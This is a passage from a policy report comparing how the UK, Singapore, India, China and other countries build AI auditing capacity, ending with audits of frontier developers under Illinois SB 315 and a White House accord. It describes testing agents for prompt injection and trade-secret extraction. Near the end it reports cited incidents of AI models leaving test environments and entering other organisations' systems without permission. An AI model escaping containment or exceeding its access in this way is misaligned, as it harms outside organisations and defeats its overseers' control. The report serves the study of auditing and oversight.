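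Another fear was that certificates would go out of date. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, someone who qualified by testing chatbots in 2024 would have had to relearn most of the job to test agents. Groves and colleagues also warn that a general certificate could give auditors false confidence in specialised fields. For example, an auditor who knows AI but not banking might pass a lending system that breaks financial rules.

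Several interviewees criticised ISO/IEC 42001 itself. One auditor said a company could meet some of its criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". Others thought even an imperfect standard gets companies started. Both views seem reasonable. A retailer that has never listed its agents will learn something from its first audit, but a customer comparing two certified retailers can't tell which did the minimum.

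Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modular "tracks", so that people can qualify in particular methods or industries. One interviewee also suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. For agents, a first level could cover scope, permissions, logs and approvals, and a separate track could cover attack testing, with a practical exam. IT auditors could then start on the first level fairly soon, without their certificates implying that they are qualified red teamers. Two interviewees added that regulators should be able to act against certified people who break professional rules. Otherwise, auditors who signed whatever a client wanted could keep their certification.

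### The UK chooses people first

The UK government counted 524 firms in the country's AI assurance market in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. These figures cover firms that sell software tools and other services as well as independent auditors, and the government says third-party assurance firms are a relatively small part of the market. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of about 80 specialised AI assurance companies.

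The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcome the barriers to adopting AI. To do so, it would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years. If each worker added as much value as in 2024, the industry would need more than 230,000 people. Better tools should reduce that number, but the present training arrangements could not support the recruitment needed to meet the forecast.

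In its September 2025 roadmap, the government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: professionalisation (certifying or registering individuals), process certification (approving particular methods) and accreditation of whole firms. It chose professionalisation as the first step. Process certification can be slow and expensive. The government cites Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying security products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost deters many firms. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and certifying a method too early could wrongly imply that experts agree on it. A firm that later found a better test might have to repeat the process before using it.

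Accreditation had a different problem, in that assurance firms sell such varied services that a single set of requirements would be hard to write, and accreditors had few standards to use. The government did see a role for accredited certification of management systems, which UKAS was then piloting, so BSI's accreditation two months later was consistent with the roadmap. It showed that accreditation works for a well-defined service such as ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but it did not help firms that specialise in testing agents by attacking them.

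Professionalisation has the same weakness in a milder form, since there is no agreement on what an AI assurance professional should know. The government accepted that it was too early for a regulated profession and proposed doing preparatory work first. It suggested starting certification with auditing, which is more mature than other kinds of assurance. Starting with people also makes practical sense, because approved methods and accredited firms are of little use without trained people, and a trained auditor can quickly adopt a new test and take the skill to another employer.

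The work took a while to start. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium under the leadership of BCS. Its founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The trade association techUK runs an advisory group for industry, as it announced in techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year the consortium has to produce:

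- a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a way for people to register under it;
- requirements for the information that clients should give assurance providers;
- recommendations on data standards and on making the UK's framework work with other countries' systems;
- recommendations on how to expand the field and whether to certify or register its members.

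The third item could help auditors of agents quite soon. If clients routinely handed over payment records and a full list of an agent's permissions, auditors would spend less of a short audit arguing about access.

According to techUK's event notice *One year on* (2026), the consortium had begun work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements by September 2026, but the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. By then the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to improve the science behind AI tests. At the end of November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) still described the consortium's work on the profession as under way. She also called for legal, risk, technical and governance staff to share a common language about agents, which suggests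 that some of the remaining work is basic.

If the consortium meets its deadlines, the first documents will be ready around the middle of 2027. The government expects work on a professional certification or registration scheme to follow. Training providers will then need time to write courses, so nobody is likely to hold a new British qualification in AI auditing before 2028. A register tied to the code of ethics could come sooner. Unless the consortium adds a test of skill, that register would list auditors who had promised to act independently without showing whether they could find faults in an agent.

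## Singapore: pairing companies with AI testers

Singapore started with testing, whereas Britain plans to start by defining the skills of an AI auditor, before it certifies anyone. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, introduced companies that use AI to firms that test it and turned what they learned into testing guides. It began accrediting testers later.

IMDA does much of this through a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation is named after AI Verify, a testing framework that IMDA released for an international pilot in May 2022. More than 50 companies showed interest, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. Companies use AI Verify to assess their own systems against 11 governance principles, so it did not by itself create work for outside testers.

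### The 2025 pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, partly to grow the market for third-party assurance. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist firms tested applications from 17 companies and public bodies that spring. About half of these 33 organisations were from Singapore, and the others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and all but one already had users.

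The tester had to be a separate organisation from the one that built or ran the application. It also had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it, and reviewing policies did not count. These are some of the pairings:

| Company | Tester | Application | What the tester looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport | PRISM Eval, Guardrails AI | Chatbot for passengers | Harmful answers, invented answers and needless refusals |
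| MIND Interview | Fairly AI | Screening of job candidates | Differences in selection rates by sex and race |
| NCS | Parasoft | Assistant that rewrites code | Breaches of NCS's security and coding rules |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Wrong amounts, dates and names |
| A high-tech manufacturer | Vulcan | Internal knowledge bot | Ways to extract trade secrets |

Many of the pairings took the company's and tester's staff a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases. With 300 tests, a tester has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

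Even specialists can misjudge how many prompts a test needs. Catching a failure that occurs on 0.01% of prompts with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article for the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, put the number at about 10,000, which gives a 63% chance of catching the failure.

### What went wrong

Test data caused the most trouble. In 13 of the 17 cases, the teams struggled to find or create realistic examples that included rare situations and attacks. Five had problems with slow or limited connections to the application, and five with confidentiality. Four testers could not see enough of what happened inside the application. The teams also spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing.

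Changi General Hospital's pairing shows why it helps to test an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. The hospital's application reads a patient's medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up checks based on medical guidelines. The hospital first used a language model to score how well the final output matched an expert's answer. Its tester, SoftServe, added two simpler checks. The first compared the extracted facts with the expert's list of facts. The second ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree and compared the result with the application's recommendation. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in how the application applied the guideline. Ordinary scripts can do both checks, so neither check depends on another model's judgement.

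The pilot gave testers less practice on agents, because only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct a sequence of actions. One was Checkmate's service for checking suspicious messages. Checkmate feared that attackers would trick the service into labelling a scam as genuine. The tester, Advai, learned what each step passed to the next and used this to improve its attacks. An auditor who saw only the service's final answer would have to guess which step to attack.

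### Testing a hiring agent

A later pairing dealt with agents more directly. In 2026 the testing firm Asenion examined Savos, a hiring agent made by impress.ai. *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance case studies* (2026) is impress.ai's own account of the pairing. Savos scores CVs against a job description and interviews candidates through a component called ScaleScreen. Recruiters can also set their own criteria, such as communication skills, for Savos to apply to CVs and interview transcripts.

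Asenion tested the scoring and the interviews, looked for bias and tried to manipulate the system. It also reviewed how impress.ai governs Savos. Its criteria included IMDA's testing guide, New York City's bias audit rules and a list of common security flaws in language-model applications.

The interviews were the hardest part to test because ScaleScreen plans each one and then chooses its questions in response to the candidate's answers. To test CV scoring for bias, a tester can change the name on a CV, run it again and compare the scores. In an interview, the same change might lead the agent to ask about leadership in one run and a gap in employment in the other. The scores could then differ because of the name, the questions or chance. A tester needs to run many interviews from the same starting state before drawing conclusions from any pattern in the scores.

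impress.ai had not designed all of its features with outside testers in mind. Both teams had to put substantial effort into restarting conversations consistently, producing comparable evidence and evaluating large numbers of interviews. The company concluded that it should plan for testing when it designs a product. The same applies to the online retailer's refund agent. If one attack leaves a note in a customer's account, the next attack starts under different conditions, so the auditor needs a test copy that is easy to reset. Building one would save auditors' time on every later audit.

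impress.ai's account is partly an advertisement, and it gives no failure rates. But a company has little commercial reason to admit that its product was hard to test, so that part is probably reliable.

### The sandbox and the testing guides

The pilot became a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on July 7, 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It expanded to cover agents, data leaks and prompt injection, according to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025). A company applies, the AI Verify Foundation introduces it to possible testers, and they negotiate their own terms. The company and tester have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, according to the foundation.

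By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, because the latest group added 13. If so, fewer applications were tested in the sandbox in ten months than in the pilot in about three. At least three of the 13 were agents or relied on them: Savos, Earlybird AI's accounting software, and *CityInsights*, a chatbot that managers at the property company City Developments use to query business data.

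Changi General Hospital, NCS and the software company Fourtitude took part in both the pilot and the 2026 group, each with a different tester the second time. Their return suggests that they found the tests useful.

IMDA used lessons from the pilot in a voluntary testing guide called a "starter kit". The draft covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. The January 2026 version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, covers five. It also advises companies on how much to test and what scores are good enough, but leaves agents to future work.

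That month IMDA also published its governance framework for agents, which recommends the limits on access and the checks on human approval described earlier. The framework is guidance, and companies can follow it without an outside audit. IMDA updated it on May 20 with case studies and advice on systems with several agents, agents bought from other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated output too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

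A second starter kit, for testing agents, followed on October 14, 2026. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on it, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). The kit has four steps: identifying the risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. Testers examine how an agent reached its result as well as the result. For example, the refund agent might pay a customer the correct $60 but open three other customers' accounts along the way. A test of the outcome alone would miss this unauthorised access, but a tester following the kit should catch it.

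The guide to testing agents came out about nine months after Singapore's digital ministry said in January that it was on its way. That is quick compared with the EU, which is still waiting for its main AI standards, though a voluntary guide needs much less agreement than a standard that determines whether a product is legal.

### Accrediting the testers

On the day it released the agent kit, IMDA announced the first five firms in the AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation checks whether a firm can perform the tests it claims to offer, using guidelines such as the first starter kit. It also checks the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Firms pay no fees and have to renew their accreditation after 12 months, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*.

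Accreditation covers only specific kinds of testing. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) quotes IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, as saying that an accredited firm is not necessarily able to test every type of AI system. Buyers who want an agent tested should therefore check what a firm is accredited to test. The agent kit came out on the same day as the list, so the foundation probably judged the first five firms mainly on their work with chatbots and similar applications.

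The foundation also has several jobs. It introduces testers to clients, helps to shape the testing guides and decides which testers to accredit. Unlike AIUC, it doesn't charge testers for accreditation or sell insurance, so it has less to gain financially from a lenient decision. But it wants the market to grow, and a long list of accredited firms would make the programme look successful. Singapore already has a separate national accreditor, which has run a programme for ISO/IEC 42001 since February 2025. It could eventually take over accrediting the testers too.

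### Practice compared with exams

All five accredited firms had tested applications in the pilot, if PwC counts as one firm. AIDX worked on three applications in the pilot and three more in the 2026 group, while Knovel worked on one and then three. Testers learn things from repeated work on different systems that they can't learn from a multiple-choice exam. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," said Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS. He found it harder to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

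A pairing can also provide this experience quickly. If the tester's staff do half of the 50 to 100 hours, they get roughly three to six working days of practice. Two or three pairings could give one person the ten audit days that ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors, though in practice a team would share the hours.

But the scheme mostly gave more experience to people who already tested AI for a living. At 50 to 100 hours each, 30 applications take 1,500 to 3,000 hours to test, or one to two years of work for one person. The few much longer tests would raise the total, but it would still occupy far fewer people than can sit an exam.

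Nobody has shown that the testers got better, either. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the pilot's test results, and no one appears to have planted faults to see which testers found them. Practice on real systems probably turns a capable security tester into an agent auditor faster, but studying for exams can teach the basics to far more people. Singapore is investing in both. In July 2026 IMDA began a three-year partnership with the IAPP, the privacy association behind the AIGP exam, to expand training in AI governance, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (2026).

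### Who pays, and who sees the results

The government pays for the introductions, the guides and the accreditation. The company pays any testing fees, so this is still an "auditee pays" arrangement. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) said that IMDA and the foundation were working towards covering part of the fees, with preference for testing done in Singapore. It also warned companies that testers might seek paid work, particularly after doing some testing for free.

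Free or subsidised tests are a sensible way to start a market because they let companies find out what they are buying. But they also give the tester a reason to please a potential client. The sandbox partly limits this problem by keeping the results between the company and the tester, who can then report embarrassing faults without harming the client in public.

But this secrecy means the scheme gives little assurance to anyone else. The published case studies describe the risks, methods and difficulties but leave out the test results. A bank that wants to buy Savos can learn that Asenion tested it, but not how often the agent failed. The sandbox does not issue certificates, and even regulators see the results only if the participants agree. The scheme is better at training testers and helping companies fix their own systems than at showing customers which agents are safe.

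### Copying the scheme in a larger country

A larger country could copy most of this cheaply. It would need a testing guide, some money for fees and a small team to arrange introductions, but no new law. If 100 testing firms each completed four pairings a year, they would test 400 applications, far too few to cover a large economy. But if each pairing included two trainees, 800 people a year would gain practical experience. By comparison, the American CMMC programme had about 1,100 certified assessors after several years.

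Finding those 100 firms would be the hard part. Singapore needed only 16 and recruited some of them from abroad. If the United States and the EU ran large schemes at the same time, they would compete for many of the same firms. Singapore's government could also easily approach a hospital, an airport and several big banks. A larger country would probably do better with separate schemes for banking, healthcare and other sectors, run by regulators that already know the companies.

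Testers also need common methods to make their results easier to compare. Participants in the pilot wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and red teaming, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Without waiting for the standard, a country starting its own scheme could give two firms the same agent with the same planted faults and publish how many each firm found.

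## India, China and countries that import auditors

Singapore recruited some of its testers from abroad, but India has a much larger pool at home, where a government agency has already vetted more than 200 security auditing firms. China relies on laboratories with close ties to the state, and many smaller countries depend on foreign firms and certificates.

### How India approves its auditors

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of "empanelled" firms that may audit IT systems. To join the list, a firm has to demonstrate its technical skills to the agency, and the Home Ministry vets its credentials, according to CERT-In's *IT Security auditing requirements of Government organizations and critical sectors* (2019). In past rounds, applicants took a practical test online and then met a technical committee. This is better evidence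 of security skill than a multiple-choice exam, but those rounds took place before companies used AI agents.

The list had 200 firms in July 2025. *Centre conducts over 9,700 cybersecurity audits of critical sectors like power, banking*, a report by the news agency IANS, gives their total number of audits, which averages about 49 per firm. PIB, the government's press office, counted 231 firms in January 2026. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Government has strengthened the legal framework pertaining to network security* (2026) put the number at 237 in March, an increase of about 18% in eight months.

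Some of these firms may already have too much work. India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) advises its members to check how many other members an auditor is serving and how large its team is before hiring it, because the exchange wants auditors to have enough time for each client. This advice would be unnecessary if every firm on the list had staff to spare, though it doesn't prove there is a shortage.

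### What the 2025 guidelines ask

CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) bind the listed firms and the organisations that the relevant laws cover. Those organisations need a full audit at least once a year, and their industry's regulator can ask for more. They also need an audit after a major change, such as a move to new technology or a new configuration that affects sensitive data, but not after a minor one. Giving the online retailer's refund agent access to customers' bank details would probably count as major, but rewriting one of the agent's instructions might count as minor, even if it made the agent much easier to trick.

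Under the guidelines, a firm may send only staff it has declared to CERT-In, and may not send freelancers, interns or people serving out their notice. CERT-In publishes each firm's staff skills and tools, and the number and type of audits the firm did in the past year. A buyer can therefore find out much more about an Indian auditor than about one accredited for AIUC-1.

Audit firms may not rely only on automated tools, or test only for the flaws on a well-known "top ten" list. The auditors sign the report, followed by a reviewer from outside the team and the head of the firm. Within five days of finishing, the firm must send CERT-In information about the audit, and CERT-In may join any audit to judge its quality. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee should not depend on the findings or on approval of the report that closes the audit. An auditor pressured by a client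 should tell CERT-In.

CERT-In also sets out penalties for poor work:

| Penalty | Examples of what can lead to it |
|---|---|
| Watch list, with a warning | A first bad report, including up to two missed vulnerabilities |
| Suspension | Several reports of missed vulnerabilities, or repeated failures in planning or coverage |
| Removal from the list | Malpractice, substandard service or failure to cover the agreed scope |
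| Legal action | Breach of trust, breaking into systems or damaging the client |

Few other schemes allow auditors to be suspended for missing faults, and New York's bias audit law has no similar penalty. There is little public evidence of how often CERT-In uses these powers. When applying the rule on missed vulnerabilities to agents, CERT-In would have to consider how the firm tested as well as what it missed, because even a competent tester can miss an attack that works only occasionally.

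The guidelines already list "Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Audits", which cover security, ethical alignment, transparency, data integrity and resistance to adversarial manipulation. Auditors may also check an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the components in an AI system.

But some of the general rules assume conventional software. Auditors must give every vulnerability a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of known flaws, but a prompt injection that works only on one retailer's agent would not normally have one. The audit certificate also records the application's version and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, but the hash of the retailer's own files would stay the same if its supplier replaced the underlying model.

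### Extending the list to agents

Much of the guidance needed to extend CERT-In's list of audit firms to agents now exists. CERT-In's 2026 blueprint on AI-assisted attacks advises companies to limit what their agents may do, monitor them continuously, keep audit logs and be able to shut them down in an emergency, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The law firm JSA (2026) notes that the blueprint also encourages continuous audits by the listed firms.

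On November 4, 2026, CERT-In issued guidelines for AI security audits. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reports that companies have to classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on how severe an incident could be, how much the model or agent decides by itself, how sensitive and exposed the data is, and whether they could reverse the damage. The depth, frequency and independence of the audit are tied to these tiers. The refund agent would score fairly badly on two of the factors, because it issues small refunds without approval and money is hard to recover from a thief.

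Audits cover nine domains, including governance, data, model risk, bias and explainability. Companies must also keep logs for 180 days, synchronise clocks across the system, and make changes to prompts and configurations traceable. This would help an auditor reconstruct what the refund agent did. But if the retailer kept logs only for the minimum period, an auditor who came once a year would find only the past six months of them, so either audits need to be more frequent or logs need to be kept longer.

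CERT-In's new guidelines don't give their legal basis, a start date or the consequences of ignoring them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), so nobody yet knows how binding they are. They also make no exception for small firms or start-ups that run high-risk or critical systems. If CERT-In enforces them, demand for audits could rise quickly, much of it from companies with little money to pay for them.

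Training has started, but on a smaller scale. *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, describes CSPAI, a certification programme that teaches AI security to cybersecurity professionals. The Government of Goa's *CERT-IN SAMVAAD 2026 CONVENES IN GOA* (2026) reports that more than 500 delegates attended the annual conference of CERT-In's listed auditors in April. At the conference, CERT-In launched a blockchain-based audit platform, and a working group reported on its progress with audit frameworks. Such a conference gives India a direct way to reach its existing auditors, which Britain lacks.

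India could probably extend its list of approved auditing firms to cover agents faster than most countries could. CERT-In already publishes the firms' skills by category and has run practical tests. It could add a category for agents and admit only firms that find planted faults in a test agent. A few dozen firms might qualify within a year. If all 237 firms eventually trained five people each, India would have about 1,200 agent testers, slightly more than the number of certified assessors in the American CMMC programme.

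Listing every firm for AI audits at once would be a mistake. Most of these firms qualified by testing networks and applications, and no published data shows how many can attack an AI agent. If "AI audit" appeared beside every name, a government buyer could not tell which firms had learned to do one.

### What India pays for an audit

Prices could also limit the supply of skilled testers. In April 2026 NICSI, a government-owned company that buys IT services for public bodies, set rates for security audits of about 80 critical government applications. Its letter to the audit firm AAA Technologies, *Empanelment of selected Agency consequent upon finalization of Request for Empanelment* (2026), lists a price of 1.35 million rupees for a medium-sized application, or about $15,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar. Prices range from about $12,000 to $20,000, depending on the application's size and whether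 it uses Aadhaar, the national identity system.

NICSI's example of a medium application has five interfaces, 50 separate connections for other software and 36 servers. The auditor reviews the source code, attacks the application, examines its databases and access rights, and works through a 282-point checklist. The first round may take up to 60 days, and the auditor must return to check the repairs. If all this took 60 days of one person's time, the firm would earn about $250 a day. AAA Technologies had to match the lowest bid to get the work.

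These rates suit a country that needs many conventional audits at a price public bodies can afford, but they may be too low to keep testers who can attack AI agents and have better-paid offers elsewhere. CERT-In could allow separate rates for agent audits, or foreign clients could pay more and draw testers away from government work.

NICSI's payment terms also seem to conflict with CERT-In's advice. The auditor can send an invoice only after it has rechecked the repairs and issued a certificate of a "safe and secure environment". CERT-In warns against tying payment to the closing of an audit, because this gives the auditor a reason to accept a weak repair. NICSI also tells auditors in its letter to follow CERT-In's guidelines, yet under its terms an auditor whose client is slow to fix its faults has to wait to be paid.

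### China's state-linked laboratories

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of AI services that could influence the public to assess the services' security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body, but the regulator's local offices also test services before approving them.

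A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document asked providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, many involving political content, discrimination and people's legal rights. A service passed the main test if at least 90% of its answers to a sample of 1,000 questions were acceptable. That threshold may be workable for a chatbot, where one bad answer often does limited harm, but a refund agent that resisted 90% of attacks would still lose a lot of money to a thief who kept trying.

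Several organisations close to the government do testing or certification:

| Organisation | Government link | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Tests of models and AI applications, including agents |
| China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) | Same ministry | AI standards and product tests |
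| China Cybersecurity Review, Certification and Market Regulation Big Data Center (CCRC) | State Administration for Market Regulation | Certification of security products and of how companies handle personal data |

These bodies are usually independent of the company that made the AI system, but not of the state. When a ministry sends an AI agent it uses to one of its own laboratories, the check does not meet the definition of a third-party audit. CAICT tests AI companies' products while also helping to write standards and supporting an industry alliance that includes those companies. This raises an objection similar to the one about AIUC, although CAICT doesn't sell insurance.

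China's older Multi-Level Protection Scheme is more like India's list. The Ministry of Public Security oversees the scheme, which sorts IT systems into five levels by the harm a failure would cause. An approved organisation must assess level-three systems every year. These assessors could check an agent's accounts, permissions and logs but would not necessarily attack it.

China's rules only partly cover AI agents. The generative AI measures apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a company's internal purchasing agent. CAICT's tests of agents are voluntary, and companies like to advertise good results. The public has little evidence of how hard the testers attack these agents or how many fail. China has enough laboratories and engineers to expand testing quickly, and the government could make it compulsory without waiting for a private market to form. Foreign customers would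 still find it hard to judge the results.

### Japan and South Korea

In Japan, public bodies normally choose cloud services from a government register called ISMAP, which began in 2020. A cloud provider hires an audit firm from a short approved list, made up largely of Japanese members of the big accounting networks. The auditor carries out prescribed checks and reports its findings, without giving an overall opinion. A committee then decides whether to register the service.

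This makes audits consistent and keeps the final decision away from a firm that the provider pays. The same method could work for the refund agent's permissions and approvals. It would work less well for attack tests, because a vendor that knows every prescribed attack can prepare its agent for only those attacks. ISMAP also registers cloud services in general, so registration provides little information about an agent that runs on one.

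South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, encourages outside checks without requiring them. Under the act, suppliers of "high-impact" AI, such as systems for medical care, hiring or loans, should try to get verification or certification before launch. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI have to give priority to products that have been verified or certified. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing organisation, already offers a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI.

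This gives suppliers a commercial reason to seek a certificate and gives testing firms time to grow, so it should avoid a queue like CMMC's. But a company that sells mostly to private customers loses little by skipping certification, and an ordinary AI agent that handles refunds would not normally count as high-impact.

### Countries that rely on foreign audits

Many governments already depend on audit systems they do not control. In 2019, for example, Colombia's financial regulator told banks to check that their cloud providers had an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, and it recognised SOC reports as evidence. Most of the big cloud providers are American, and accountants abroad write their SOC reports. Colombia therefore doesn't have to train cloud auditors for data centres it can't easily visit, but its banks depend on foreign accounting rules and peer reviewers to catch a copied report.

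Nigeria has combined foreign and local audits. Its central bank requires companies that handle card payments to follow PCI DSS, a security standard owned by a council that the card networks founded. The council decides which firms may assess compliance. For data protection, Nigeria began licensing local firms in 2019 to advise companies and file yearly audit reports. These firms know Nigerian law and charge local prices. They could learn to check an AI agent's permissions and handling of personal data, though someone else would probably have to do the testing that involves attacking the agent at first.

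Dubai writes its own rules but uses foreign auditors. Cloud providers that serve the emirate's government need certification under a Dubai Electronic Security Center standard. BSI assessed Amazon's cloud for this certification in 2023. A rich government can use this approach to get experienced auditors quickly while keeping control of the rules. It will still have to compete for those auditors if larger markets require audits of agents.

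None of the three systems was designed for agents, and there is little public evidence about who tests agents in these countries. The foreign certificates could mislead buyers as well as reassure them. A bank in Bogotá might accept a SOC 2 report for a customer-service agent because it already accepts one for cloud storage, even though nobody has tested whether the agent can be tricked.

### Price, recognition and language

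Published prices for agent audits in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf are hard to find, but the basic problem is that foreign auditors' fees reflect foreign wages and can be too high for the amount a local business could lose. Suppose a foreign firm charges $1,500 a day and needs ten days to audit a refund agent for a retailer in Nairobi. The bill is $15,000 before travel, which could be more than the retailer pays a local developer for a year. If the agent pays out only $5,000 a month in refunds, the retailer would be sensible to lower the agent's limit and skip the audit.

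Remote work reduces the cost of importing auditors. A tester in India can attack an agent in Kenya without travelling, and Indian prices are far below American ones. But data rules can make this harder. CERT-In requires its listed firms to store client data only in India, and they need written permission to share it with an overseas partner. If a Kenyan company's regulator wanted the data to stay in Kenya, the company would have to give the Indian auditor access without letting it keep copies.

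Mutual recognition between accreditation bodies helps countries accept each other's ISO/IEC 42001 and other accredited certificates. Small countries can also share an accreditor. The Southern African Development Community set up one body, SADCAS, to accredit laboratories and certification bodies in more than a dozen countries that might struggle to support their own.

But these arrangements don't cover every approval. The Indian government decides who is on CERT-In's list, and no general agreement obliges other countries to accept its decision. Nor does one oblige them to accept Singapore's accredited testers or AIUC's auditors. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more readily accepted abroad, but it is not evidence of how an agent behaves.

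Test laboratories have their own recognition system, based on the standard ISO/IEC 17025. It could eventually let a laboratory in Nairobi test an agent for customers in London. The laboratory would first need a precise test method that an accreditor could check, and Singapore's proposed standard for testing generative AI might provide part of one. Until then, each buyer has to decide whether to trust a foreign test.

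Even a skilled foreign tester may miss attacks in a local language. Customers of the Nairobi retailer might write in English, Swahili or a mixture of both, with slang that a translation program handles badly. In 2025 AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries, including Kenya, jointly tested language models in ten languages. They found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the scores an AI judge gave the answers.

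Local testers have an advantage here, even if they are new to AI. A foreign firm could supply the attack methods and the test system, while people in Nairobi rewrite the attacks as messages a real customer might send and judge the agent's replies. The retailer should also ask for separate results for each language. If a tester runs 900 attacks in English and 20 in Swahili, the overall failure rate can be very low even when Swahili speakers can easily steal from the retailer through the agent.

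## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

The online retailer's auditor, whether local or foreign, can seldom examine the model behind the refund agent. The retailer and thousands of other companies rent that model from the same frontier AI developer. If the developer releases a careless update or lets someone steal customers' messages, many agents have the same problem at once, and the retailer can't fix it.

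Developers have had trouble controlling their own models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The retailer could not learn how likely the model is to do this from its agent's logs, even if it read all of them.

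An auditor with access inside the developer could find out how it tests a new version of its model, who can alter the model and who can read customers' data. Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. They would have auditors examine the whole company, because a model can pass its tests and still be unsafe if staff ignore the results. One such audit could serve all the developer's customers.

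### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the first American state to require these audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier developers, and DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar except for Illinois's audit requirement.

The audit requirement covers companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company that must be audited, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the previous year's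 revenue.

Illinois's AI safety law requires an independent third party to audit a covered developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). One of the developer's main duties is to publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and secures its models. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes the audit as a check against this framework. The developer therefore sets much of the standard it is audited against. An auditor can check whether the developer ran a specific set of hacking tests it promised to run before every release, but has little to check if the framework promises only "appropriate testing".

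The law firms describe the auditor only as an independent third party, but an independent auditor may not be able to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound. Unless Illinois adds a test of auditors' skill before 2028, it could repeat the experience of New York City, where almost anyone independent may perform bias audits. Illinois does have rules on auditors' access to information and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

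### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

The two-page document asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
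- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
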